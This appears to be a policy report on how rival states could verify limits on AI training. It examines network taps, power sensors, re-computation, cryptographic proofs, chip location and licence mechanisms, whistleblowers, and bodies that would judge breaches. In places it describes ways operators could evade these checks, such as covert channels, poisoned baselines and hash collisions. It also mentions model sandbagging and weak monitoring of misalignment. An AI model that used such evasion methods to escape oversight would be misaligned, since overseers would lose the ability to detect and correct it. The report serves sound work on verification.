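A tap on the outside cables records what enters and leaves, but it does not show a training run that stays inside the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, therefore aim to stop an operator from getting the results of hidden work out of the building. Their device would also remove ways to hide data in the traffic, such as in unused fields or the timing of messages.

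An operator might still hide information in the model's answers. In the paper's worst case, a large model could be smuggled out this way within days. Exact re-computation should prevent most of this leakage. The design also depends on guards and sensors to ensure that there is no other cable or radio link. Nobody had tested the complete device when the paper appeared, although the paper estimated that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

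Inspectors can also look for hidden training by measuring electricity use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned the patterns of the two permitted activities, answering requests and standing idle, and flagged everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In continuous use, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds.

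The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held, 29,000 chips would produce about 79,000 false alarms a day. Kimpson used a tiny model on a single chip and did not test the program against an operator who adapts to it. The method also requires a baseline recorded only from permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the baseline, the program may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors can test the alarm by running some known training, but this reveals only some of the failures.

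Companies have begun to combine verification methods. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot in which the hardware engineering firm used network taps and re-computation together on a rack of H200s. It also reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

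Another company, Lucid, is fitting its verification equipment to 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute, whose specialists will try to defeat the equipment. According to the start-up's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Lucid will not see their test plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails. The project is due to take 18 months. Lucid calls its system "not a treaty-grade verification stack", and says that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

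### Six layers and a jointly verified data centre

Baker and colleagues would combine these devices with evidence from people. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Some versions are already common | Features that withstand a hostile state |
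| Network taps | Inspectors compare traffic with the operator's declarations | Components and small pilots | Taps for the fastest links, methods of analysis and trusted clusters |
| Analogue sensors | Inspectors compare electricity use with declared work | Laboratory tests | Accurate predictions for large sites and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations privately | Precedents in other fields | Protection from the employee's own government |
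| Staff interviews | Inspectors ask agreed questions | Precedents in arms control | A reliable way to recognise lies |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | Large agencies in some states | Findings that third parties can check |

If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would catch it about 88 per cent of the time. Real layers would probably not fail independently. For example, corrupt guards could let an operator bypass both the taps and the sensors.

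Baker and colleagues think states could start using the layers that rely on people at short notice, but that a determined state could probably get around the devices until research improves them. Keeping errors small might take one device for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. Ordinary visits to data centres need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

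Harack and colleagues propose a similar division of work. Devices in ordinary data centres would collect evidence, and a jointly verified data centre, perhaps on neutral ground, would analyse it. The scheme is designed to work even when developers can split training among small sites and armies use AI for secret work that the treaty also covers. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in weapons.

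Other estimates vary widely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from a panel of independent scientists, considers verification equipment built into or attached to computing hardware. The most optimistic experts expected it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible. A working demonstration within a year or two seems plausible, since most of the components exist. Equipment that China and the United States would both trust in hundreds of buildings would take much more work, and Harack and colleagues' estimate of five years looks more realistic for that.

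### Could mathematics replace the trusted cluster?

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, an operator could prove that an answer came from the model with a certain hash while keeping the model's weights secret. Inspectors would check the proof on their own computers, so there would be no need for a guarded, shared room.

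The difficulty is that producing the proof takes a lot of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that checking one takes little. In a comparison by *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an existing system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one use of a model with seven billion parameters and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but it relies on an assumption about how models behave instead of standard cryptographic assumptions. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times from 16 seconds for a very small model to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion parameters, on a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

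Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say existing proof systems can handle models of up to about 13 billion parameters, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. They cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a whole training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the run itself. On the same chips, proving a 100-day run would take about 137,000 years.

Sampling would reduce this burden. Even if proving an answer took 500,000 times as much computing as producing it, an operator that had to prove one answer in 50 million would need only about 1 per cent more computing. If it gave a billion answers a day, inspectors would receive 20 proofs a day and could complete 300 checks in 15 days. They would still need taps or something similar, because a proof about one answer cannot reveal work that the operator left off the list.

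Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to apply the same idea to training. Before training starts, the developer would commit to its data, its starting weights and a private description of the model. During the run, taps and hashes would record parts of the calculation, and inspectors would demand proofs for randomly chosen steps. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a $100 million run, and that a proof of concept is about 36 months away. They list 13 open problems. The design also does not yet cover models that use only some of their parameters at a time, or the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, both of which are now important at the frontier.

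### What if the cryptography is weak?

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They had found cryptographic weaknesses that they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government about the weaknesses but restricted access to the findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect hashes, digital signatures, encryption or something that data-centre checks would not use.

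A weakness in a hash formula could let an operator prepare two different records with the same hash, run one and show inspectors the other. The parties could reduce this risk by using two unrelated formulas, since an operator would have to defeat both to cheat. They could also calculate new hashes for stored records before an old formula became unsafe. A flaw in a zero-knowledge system would be worse, because a false proof might look exactly like a true one.

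In Cankaya's design, confidential records never leave the building, even in encrypted form, so a rival could not collect them now and decode them in ten years. Broken encryption would therefore do less damage to this design, which is a good reason to start with re-computation and add mathematical proofs later.

The political effect may be more immediate. The US government has heard about weaknesses that China's government may not know of, so Chinese negotiators have some reason to distrust any formula that Americans recommend. American negotiators could also suspect that China has discovered others. The parties could each choose one formula and use both.

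### Testing a model without seeing it

The sample rule also requires safety tests, in which both sides have secrets to protect. The developer does not want foreigners to copy its model. The testers do not want the developer to see their questions, because the developer could train the model to pass, and because some questions about biological weapons are dangerous in themselves.

Both sides could load their material into a trusted cluster and run a test program that each had read beforehand, and only the score would leave the cluster. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that recent chips already allow some tests of this kind, though probably not securely enough to stop every state. For the most sensitive work, it suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

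A secure room does not make a test more reliable. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, when a model performs worse than it could, among the open problems. The parties would also have to update the tests as models improved, and a government might suspect that a rival wanted a new test mainly to delay that government's leading company.

### Asking the people who work there

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret from their own staff. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. With 30 carefully chosen people, it would be 26 per cent. Automation will probably make such small teams more practical, since AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories.

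In the programme Baker and colleagues describe, employees could confidentially read some of their employer's declarations and compare them with what they knew. Inspectors would meet them regularly in person, so that an employer could not easily silence someone. Employees could also report anonymously. Interviews might expose lies by employees who did not intend to report anything, because they would have to keep their stories consistent with one another. Inspectors would ask only questions within an agreed scope, to protect other secrets.

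These methods need little equipment, but they probably conflict with state secrecy laws more than any other checks discussed here do. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids people in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. China's counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, also covers documents and data related to national security. The US Espionage Act makes it a crime to pass national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it. An engineer who told inspectors about a secret military training run could go to prison in either country.

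A treaty could require each party to change its law so that employees may answer agreed questions from inspectors. Governments would argue about who else could attend the interviews. Chinese officials took part when American regulators interviewed auditors in Hong Kong, and the arrangement still exposed poor audits. Interviews with officials present would work much less well for an engineer whose own government had ordered the violation. A private meeting would be more useful to inspectors, but a security agency would see it as a chance for foreigners to recruit a spy.

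### Reviewers inside an AI company

Anthropic has accepted close access by outsiders from its own country. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to examiners who work permanently inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that allow it to remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

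In a review from the same month, METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. But examples redacted from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers had to take this conclusion on trust because they could not see the examples. A rival government might refuse to do so, especially if the reviewers came from the country under inspection.

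The arrangement shows that a leading developer can work with resident reviewers and still protect some secrets. It does not show that Anthropic would accept reviewers the Chinese government had chosen, or that the US government would allow Anthropic to do so. Anthropic invited METR, but treaty inspectors would need access to companies that did not want them.

### Which objections would governments raise?

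Engineers mostly ask whether a check would work. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, explicitly leave sovereignty out of their assessment. The table shows how each method affects the six sovereignty interests.

| Method | Interests most at stake | What could make it easier to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Territorial control, state secrecy | The host sees everything the tap sends out |
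| Electricity sensors | State secrecy | Sensors send alarms and keep the measurements on site |
| Re-computation in the host's building | Commercial and state secrecy | Each side uses its own computers |
| Re-computation at a neutral site | Commercial and state secrecy, territorial control | Joint guards and small samples |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Technological independence | Public formulas and home-made software |
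| Confidential model tests | Commercial secrecy, control of information | Tests limited to agreed dangers |
| Staff interviews | State secrecy, territorial control | A fixed list of questions |
| Whistleblower programmes | State secrecy, control of information | Reports limited to breaches of the agreement |

The location of the trusted cluster could decide whether states accept re-computation. A neutral site would give inspectors more confidence that the host had not interfered, but a government would have to send its best model and its citizens' conversations abroad. The United States would probably object to that as strongly as China would. Putting the cluster in the host's building would avoid the transfer, but foreign technicians and guards would need regular access. The Soviet Union accepted resident inspectors at Votkinsk, but they stayed outside the plant.

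Cankaya's approach does well on equal standing and technological independence, because both countries could install identical equipment and neither would have to rely on the other's chips. States without large data centres would have nothing to inspect at home and little expertise in inspecting others, so they might want an international body to take part in the checks.

Whether control of information becomes an issue depends on what the cluster examines. Cankaya would let inspectors' programs read sampled conversations to look for forbidden uses. Even if only a verdict left the cluster, a government might object to foreign software judging what its citizens had asked. The sample rule only requires inspectors to know which model produced an answer, so leaving out the content of conversations would remove this objection without weakening the rule.

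Military data centres are the hardest case. Harack and colleagues designed their scheme to cover secret work, but the United States, China and Russia would all probably ask for exemptions, and an exempt site would be the obvious place for a secret training run. A compromise would cap the number of AI chips at exempt sites and let inspectors count them under managed access. With 2,900 of the chips in the example, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 1,000 days instead of 100. Negotiators would have to lower the cap as chips became faster.

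## Would a state trust monitoring devices built into AI chips?

Inspectors who count the chips in a building learn only where the chips were that day. Chips that could prove their location and report what software they were running would make many visits unnecessary, and could provide data from rooms that inspectors may not enter. But the host government would have to trust the chips' designer, which for most frontier AI is the American company Nvidia.

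### Locating a chip by timing its replies

A trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, while the landmark measures the delay. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance in km = 150 × reply time in milliseconds

Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which would lower the limit to 100 km per millisecond. A cautious checker would still use 150 km, because a cheater might have a radio link.

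Suppose a chip in Malaysia replies to a landmark in Singapore in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 km of Singapore, which rules out China, since even the island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 km away and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. But a reply that takes 20 milliseconds could come from Hainan or from a Malaysian data centre with a congested network. The method can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one, so the checker needs landmarks in many places.

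A relay computer next to the landmark would help a cheater only if it had the chip's key, so Scher and Thiergart regard protecting the key as the main security problem.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not a declared data centre from a secret one across town. The method therefore suits export controls better than a treaty that limits training.

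### Attestation and licences

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about itself. The chip calculates a hash of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and signs the hash together with a random number from the checker. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. The checker then compares the hash with a list of hashes of approved firmware. Nvidia already runs an online service that does this for some of its chips.

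A chip with approved firmware can still run a forbidden training job. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that chips log what they run, for confidential analysis. They think this could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other method. But nobody has worked out how to check the logged code reliably when the operator tries to disguise it.

A licensed chip would run only while its signed licence was valid, and the licence might expire after 30 days or a set number of operations. If expiry dates were spread evenly over 30 days, half the chips in a data centre would stop within 15 days of the issuer refusing renewals.

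Another design fixes a limit on communication when the chips are installed. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry answers to users but not the much larger volume of data that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together.

| Function | Status in late 2026 | What a foreign operator could do with it |
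|---|---|---|
| Timed location check | In limited use | Learn roughly where the chips are |
| Attestation of identity and firmware | In products | Learn which chips and firmware a site uses |
| Signed log of work done | Design, using some existing features | Learn what a site trains or runs |
| Fixed limit on outside links | Design | Nothing more after installation |
| Expiring licence | Design | Stop the chips by refusing renewal |

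### The dispute over the H20

In May 2025, Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have security mechanisms against smuggling. According to the bill's findings, these mechanisms could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to more partners (Office of Rep. Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get into a system) in the H20. Nvidia had designed this less powerful chip for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator mentioned the calls in Congress for tracking functions, so an American proposal had raised suspicion about a chip already on sale.

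Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on 5 August in Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Brodkin (2025) reported in *Nvidia warns of "disaster" if it has to put kill switch* that Reber also urged American policymakers not to require them. Reber cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip from the 1990s with built-in access for the authorities, which the government abandoned after researchers found flaws in it.

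There seems to be no public technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. But Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter, because a company that had built one under secret orders would also deny it. Reber had worked in US government cybersecurity, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), and that probably did not reassure Beijing.

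### The American bill and Nvidia's software

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee still approved it that month, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

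Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

By early December 2026 the Act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill. Congress was on track to pass the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

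*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, lets the Commerce Department choose among mechanisms that include on-site audits, declarations by a reliable company that it still controls its chips, and location checks using a trusted landmark server. Commerce could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. A treaty would also need a record of chips inside the United States, which the amendment does not cover.

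In 2025 Nvidia described its own optional monitoring software, which could read data from a customer's chips but not change their settings. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no start date. The software estimates location from signal delays and other server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

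Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the world total that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. According to Converge Digest, Fleet Intelligence's attestation works only on the two newest chip generations, which excludes both the H100 and the H20.

In 2025 Reber distinguished backdoors from optional software that the user controls. But an overseas cloud company that needs Nvidia's chips will soon have to use the software.

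### Is a location check a harmful hidden function?

The United States and China could both cite norm (i) on the UN's 2015 list, which is meant to let users trust the products they buy and to prevent "harmful hidden functions". The United States could argue that attestation serves the first aim by exposing chips with altered firmware, while China could argue that a tracking function in a chip is itself a harmful hidden function.

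A location check required by a published law is hardly hidden, but it could still be harmful, depending on how harm is defined. The sixth expert group's 2021 report gives some guidance, since it addresses functions that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems. Revealing a chip's approximate location reduces confidentiality a little, while a remote off switch threatens availability much more directly. A disclosed location check might therefore be acceptable under the norm, while a secret off switch would be very hard to defend. The UN talks did not give anyone the authority to decide such cases.

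Suppose a company in Shanghai legally buys 10,000 American chips with location checks. The US government could use regular replies from each chip to check that none has gone to a prohibited military laboratory. The Chinese government would see the same replies as giving a rival a map of part of China's computing capacity, which could help that rival tighten export controls or choose targets in a war. In its 2021 paper, China objects to foreign access to digital infrastructure without permission, and the fact that the company bought the chips would do little to weaken that objection.

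American allies have concerns too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, argues that location features would create new vulnerabilities in the systems of every country that buys the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that location checks can protect privacy, and that without them the government must either restrict exports broadly or accept more smuggling.

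Some importers will accept the checks if that gets them chips. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells servers in Malaysia, complained in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that honest customers there faced another layer of compliance. But if promising to install the software helped them get approval, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it". China has less reason to accept, because the bill's looser controls are meant for partners, and the checks are meant to keep chips out of China, among other places.

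### A device that reports and a device that can switch off

A treaty could meet much of the objection to reporting, because a government can consent to foreigners knowing roughly where its chips are. Consenting to an off switch would be much harder. A state that leaves a treaty can send inspectors home and stop sending declarations, but if its chips need a foreign permit every 30 days, leaving could shut down its data centres within a month. The permit would weaken the state's control over its territory, since a foreign official could stop machines there without local consent. It would also weaken the state's technological independence, even if the issuer never refused a renewal, because the issuer could threaten to refuse during an unrelated dispute over trade or Taiwan. The United States would surely refuse to give China such power over American data centres.

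Licences do have an advantage for verification, because a chip with a licence would stop working if it stayed out of contact for too long. When a chip with only a location check stops replying, it might be broken, in storage or part of a secret training run, and somebody has to find out which. Licences would also deal with smuggled chips, whose owners have no reason to answer questions about them.

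Baker and colleagues advise caution with mechanisms that also serve as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. If the United States and China both had to sign every renewal, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing. If both instead had to agree before a chip was shut down, a government that was cheating could protect itself by withholding its agreement. Giving the decision to a larger group would avoid both problems, but each government would have to accept that it could be outvoted.

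The two kinds of device are also hard to separate, because a software update could turn one into the other. Whoever can install new firmware could in principle add an off switch to a chip that was sold with only a location check. Huizenga's amendment provides that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, or a "geofence" that disables a chip outside an approved area. But it does not forbid the department to require either, and it allows for "enhanced" mechanisms after later reviews. A treaty would need an explicit ban on remote disabling and a way for the host to inspect and delay updates.

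Even protection against tampering can disable a chip. Scher and Thiergart describe one design in which the chip and a secure processor sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects an attempt to open the enclosure. A faulty sensor could therefore destroy expensive hardware without any foreign official deciding to do so.

### Could rivals build hardware that both trust?

Publishing the design would let Chinese engineers search it for backdoors. Nvidia is unlikely to publish the design of a whole chip, because that would reveal its most valuable secrets to competitors, so Baker and colleagues propose open, thoroughly vetted designs for the security features only. But a clean design does not show that the factory built it, and British reviewers had the same kind of problem with Huawei's code. Comparing a scan of a finished chip with its published design is still an open research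 problem.

To reduce suspicion of the factory, the two countries could design and make the security hardware together. They are very unlikely to jointly produce the most advanced chips while the United States is trying to keep them from China, and most of those chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. A small, separate security processor would be more realistic, because it could be made with older methods that both countries have. Each side could send engineers to watch production. That would be slow and expensive, and an engineer who helped build the device would also know where to attack it.

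Both sides could also cut open a random sample of finished chips. As with data-centre records, a sample of 300 would very probably include an altered chip if 1 per cent had been altered, but probably not if only 0.1 per cent had. At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, that sample would cost $9 million, not including the microscopes. Sample size would matter less if the designer had put a backdoor in every chip, but inspectors would still struggle to recognise it among the H100's 80 billion transistors, particularly as some alterations barely change what a microscope shows.

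It may be better to attach a separate device than to change the chip itself. The host could install the device after both sides had examined it. Baker and colleagues note that some versions, including network taps and power sensors, would work with existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think one version of a secure processor could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to chips already in use. The host would still control the building and could try to interfere with the device, so the other side would want seals, cameras or visits. The device might also miss work that never left the chip, and the most secure versions would require redesigning the hardware around them.

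A one-way data link could let a monitoring device send reports while preventing it from receiving commands. In its simplest form, the link is an optical fibre with only a light source at the device's end and only a detector at the other. The host's engineers can check this physically, without trusting any software. However, technicians must visit to make repairs and install updates. A one-way link also cannot support a timed location check or ordinary attestation, since both require the device to receive a random number. The device could still leak secrets through the link, so the host would need its own copy of everything the device sends.

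Rival states seem more likely to accept an attached device with an open design and a one-way link than a feature built into the chip. The device would probably be less precise, but the host could remove it if the agreement ended and keep using its chips.

### What about chips made in China?

None of the American requirements would apply to a chip that Huawei designs and makes in China. Huawei's output is still small compared with Nvidia's, but it could be enough to break a training limit. If Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia runs entirely on the company's own chips, it could complete more than two training runs of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

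China could build location checks and attestation into Huawei's chips, but the United States would have to trust them. A chip made by the country under inspection might report approved firmware while running something else, or give its key to a second device that answered in its place. China would likewise suspect the features in American chips. A treaty could set a common standard and let each side test the other's chips, though testers would face the same problems with open designs and samples. Attached devices would be more useful, because both sides could use the same ones on Nvidia and Huawei hardware, and manufacturers' records could show how many each site needed.

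Strict American requirements might also increase demand for Chinese chips. Huizenga's amendment allows for this by letting the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and export law has not dealt with the large supply of foreign chips outside the rules. The location checks could therefore lapse just as China began producing enough chips to make a record of American chips badly incomplete.

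## Who would judge a breach, and what have governments said they would accept?

Suppose two rival countries have agreed to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, uses a similar US–China deal as its test case. Meters at one data centre show that 20,000 chips ran at full load for 58 days, which is enough for a run of that size. The operator did not declare a run. It says the chips were answering users' questions, and that a storage failure destroyed the records that would prove it.

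Engineers can establish how much computing took place and which records are missing. They may not be able to tell whether a failure was accidental or whether the host government knew about it, and they have no authority to decide how to respond. An AI agreement could assign these decisions to several kinds of body.

| Body | Who establishes the facts? | Who decides whether it was a breach? | How could the host block a finding? |
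|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state commission | Experts from both governments | Both governments together | By disagreeing |
| Paired inspectorate | Inspectors from the other country | A joint commission | By splitting the commission |
| International agency | The agency's staff | A board of member states | By refusing access or winning votes |
| National regulators | The host's own regulator | The same regulator, unless others stop recognising it | By controlling the regulator |
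| Scientific panel | Independent experts | Each government for itself | By withholding data |

### Two governments, or two teams of inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union created a joint commission in 1972 to discuss suspected breaches of their arms control agreements in private. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Soviet officials claimed it was for tracking spacecraft. The commission could not settle the dispute, and the Soviet government admitted the breach only in 1989.

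In the data-centre dispute, a private commission would let the rival ask for the damaged disks and let the host correct an honest mistake without public embarrassment. But six years is far too long for AI, since the same chips could complete more than 35 further runs in that time. Other countries would have no say, even though a dangerous model could affect them too.

Argentina and Brazil went further in 1991 and founded a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants. A commission with two members from each country oversees the agency. A similar body for AI would let the rival's engineers examine the failed storage system, but the commission could still split two against two. Argentina and Brazil reduced that problem by also admitting the IAEA, so outsiders have independent information if the two governments disagree.

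The conditions were also unusually good. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and their presidents had visited each other's sensitive nuclear plants before the agency existed. The United States and China would start with much less trust. Even American companies find mutual testing difficult. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models earlier in the year.

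Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, checks civilian material even in France, which has nuclear weapons. A regional body like this would suit AI less well as long as most frontier developers are in two countries on different continents.

### An international agency, or regulators that others recognise

At the IAEA, inspectors report to the director general, who reports to a board of 35 states. The board decides whether a country has broken its obligations and can refer the case to the Security Council. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors.

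Israel had prepared the attack well before the vote, so the finding probably did not cause it. But a government under suspicion will remember that the attack followed the finding. In the 2017 cyber talks, Cuba's delegate warned that accusations could be used to justify force, and an AI agency whose board both interprets the evidence and recommends a response would raise the same fear. The missing records in the data-centre dispute would matter less once 35 governments were deciding whom to support.

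Belfield would give an international agency a narrower job. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems, promote research and share its benefits. Under a separate agreement, countries without a certified system could not import the most advanced chips. This penalty would not need the Security Council's approval. It could work because, as Belfield notes, many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the main list of controlled nuclear goods has six to 59 manufacturers.

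The penalty would be effective against importers but would hardly threaten the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. China would have reason to see it as an extension of American export controls, which Belfield intends to build on. Belfield also models the import rule on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has refused to join for more than half a century because the treaty gives five nuclear powers a special status.

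Governments could also accept each other's findings without an agency. The United States and the EU already do this for many inspections of medicine factories. In the data centre case, the host's regulator would investigate the storage failure and the rival would accept its report. No foreigner would enter the building, so this option protects territorial control and state secrets better than the others. It is also the easiest to abuse if the host government ordered the run.

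Neither the United States nor China has a suitable regulator yet. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who understand frontier models usually lack power over them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and cannot stop a release. The White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing evaluations for a time. Several Chinese ministries and security agencies could claim responsibility for frontier risks, but none has clear authority to evaluate them.

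An executive order of June 2026 gave American security agencies a larger role in testing AI models. It encourages developers to let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The benchmark that identifies those models is classified because it could reveal what the agencies know about cyber operations. That may be sensible for domestic security, but China could hardly accept the result of a test whose standard it cannot see.

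The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a check that would make national oversight somewhat harder to evade. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a very capable model, and the company renting out the chips would confirm that notification before granting access. To rent chips, the operator in the example would have needed a false notification or a dishonest supplier. The check would not help if the developer owned the chips.

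### Scientists who report facts but assign no blame

Nuclear test monitoring already separates measurement from judgement. The organisation preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, collects signals from stations around the world and shares the data and its analysis with member states. Under the treaty, those states decide whether a tremor was a nuclear explosion.

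An AI panel could similarly report that 20,000 chips had run for 58 days, that the records were missing and that the disks showed no sign of physical damage, but it would not call this a breach. Governments would probably accept such a panel more readily than an agency that votes on guilt, and of the five bodies it keeps fact-finding furthest from punishment. Its weakness is that it needs data from inside the host's building, whereas seismographs can detect an explosion from other countries.

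Separating fact-finding from attribution proved useful in Syria. The OPCW's fact-finding mission could establish that someone had used chemical weapons, but had no mandate to say who. In 2015 the Security Council created a second team to identify those responsible. That team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack in April 2017, and Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate later that year. The fact-finding mission continued to collect evidence. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself, over Russian opposition.

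If one body had done both jobs under the Security Council, the veto would have ended both. The OPCW's members were able to replace the second team because the organisation can decide by a two-thirds vote. States could not have done this in the UN cyber talks, which needed consensus.

### What if the accused state blocks the finding?

A determined government can usually block the procedure well before anyone argues about the evidence. In December 2025, for example, Russia prevented a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention from adopting an agenda, and the meeting lasted one day.

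The World Trade Organization tried to make its rulings hard to block by having them take effect unless every member, including the one that won the case, votes to reject them. The United States stopped the process anyway by refusing to approve new judges for the appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. An AI agreement would therefore need a default for appointments as well as rulings. For example, existing panel members could stay until governments agreed on replacements.

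The parties could also decide in advance what happens if evidence is missing. If a host did not admit the technical team within ten days, the team would publish the evidence it had and record the refusal. The site would then face closer monitoring until its records were complete. This monitoring would be a precaution that implies no guilt, so it could start without a vote on blame. The deadline has to be short because a two-month delay would give the host time to finish another training run.

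No procedure could force the United States or China to comply, and their incentives would matter more than the procedure. According to the War on the Rocks essay, advance warning appeals to both sides only under certain conditions, one of which is that neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that did expect this might accept any penalty in the treaty to get ahead.

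Negotiators do not need to settle all of this before they start. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends setting up an incomplete system early, with the legal authority and precedents to let states close its gaps quickly once they have the political will.

### What has the United States said?

The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected global AI governance. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a UN meeting in September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, Axios (2025) reported. He also called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. A month later, in the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), American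 diplomats called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive" and insisted that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty".

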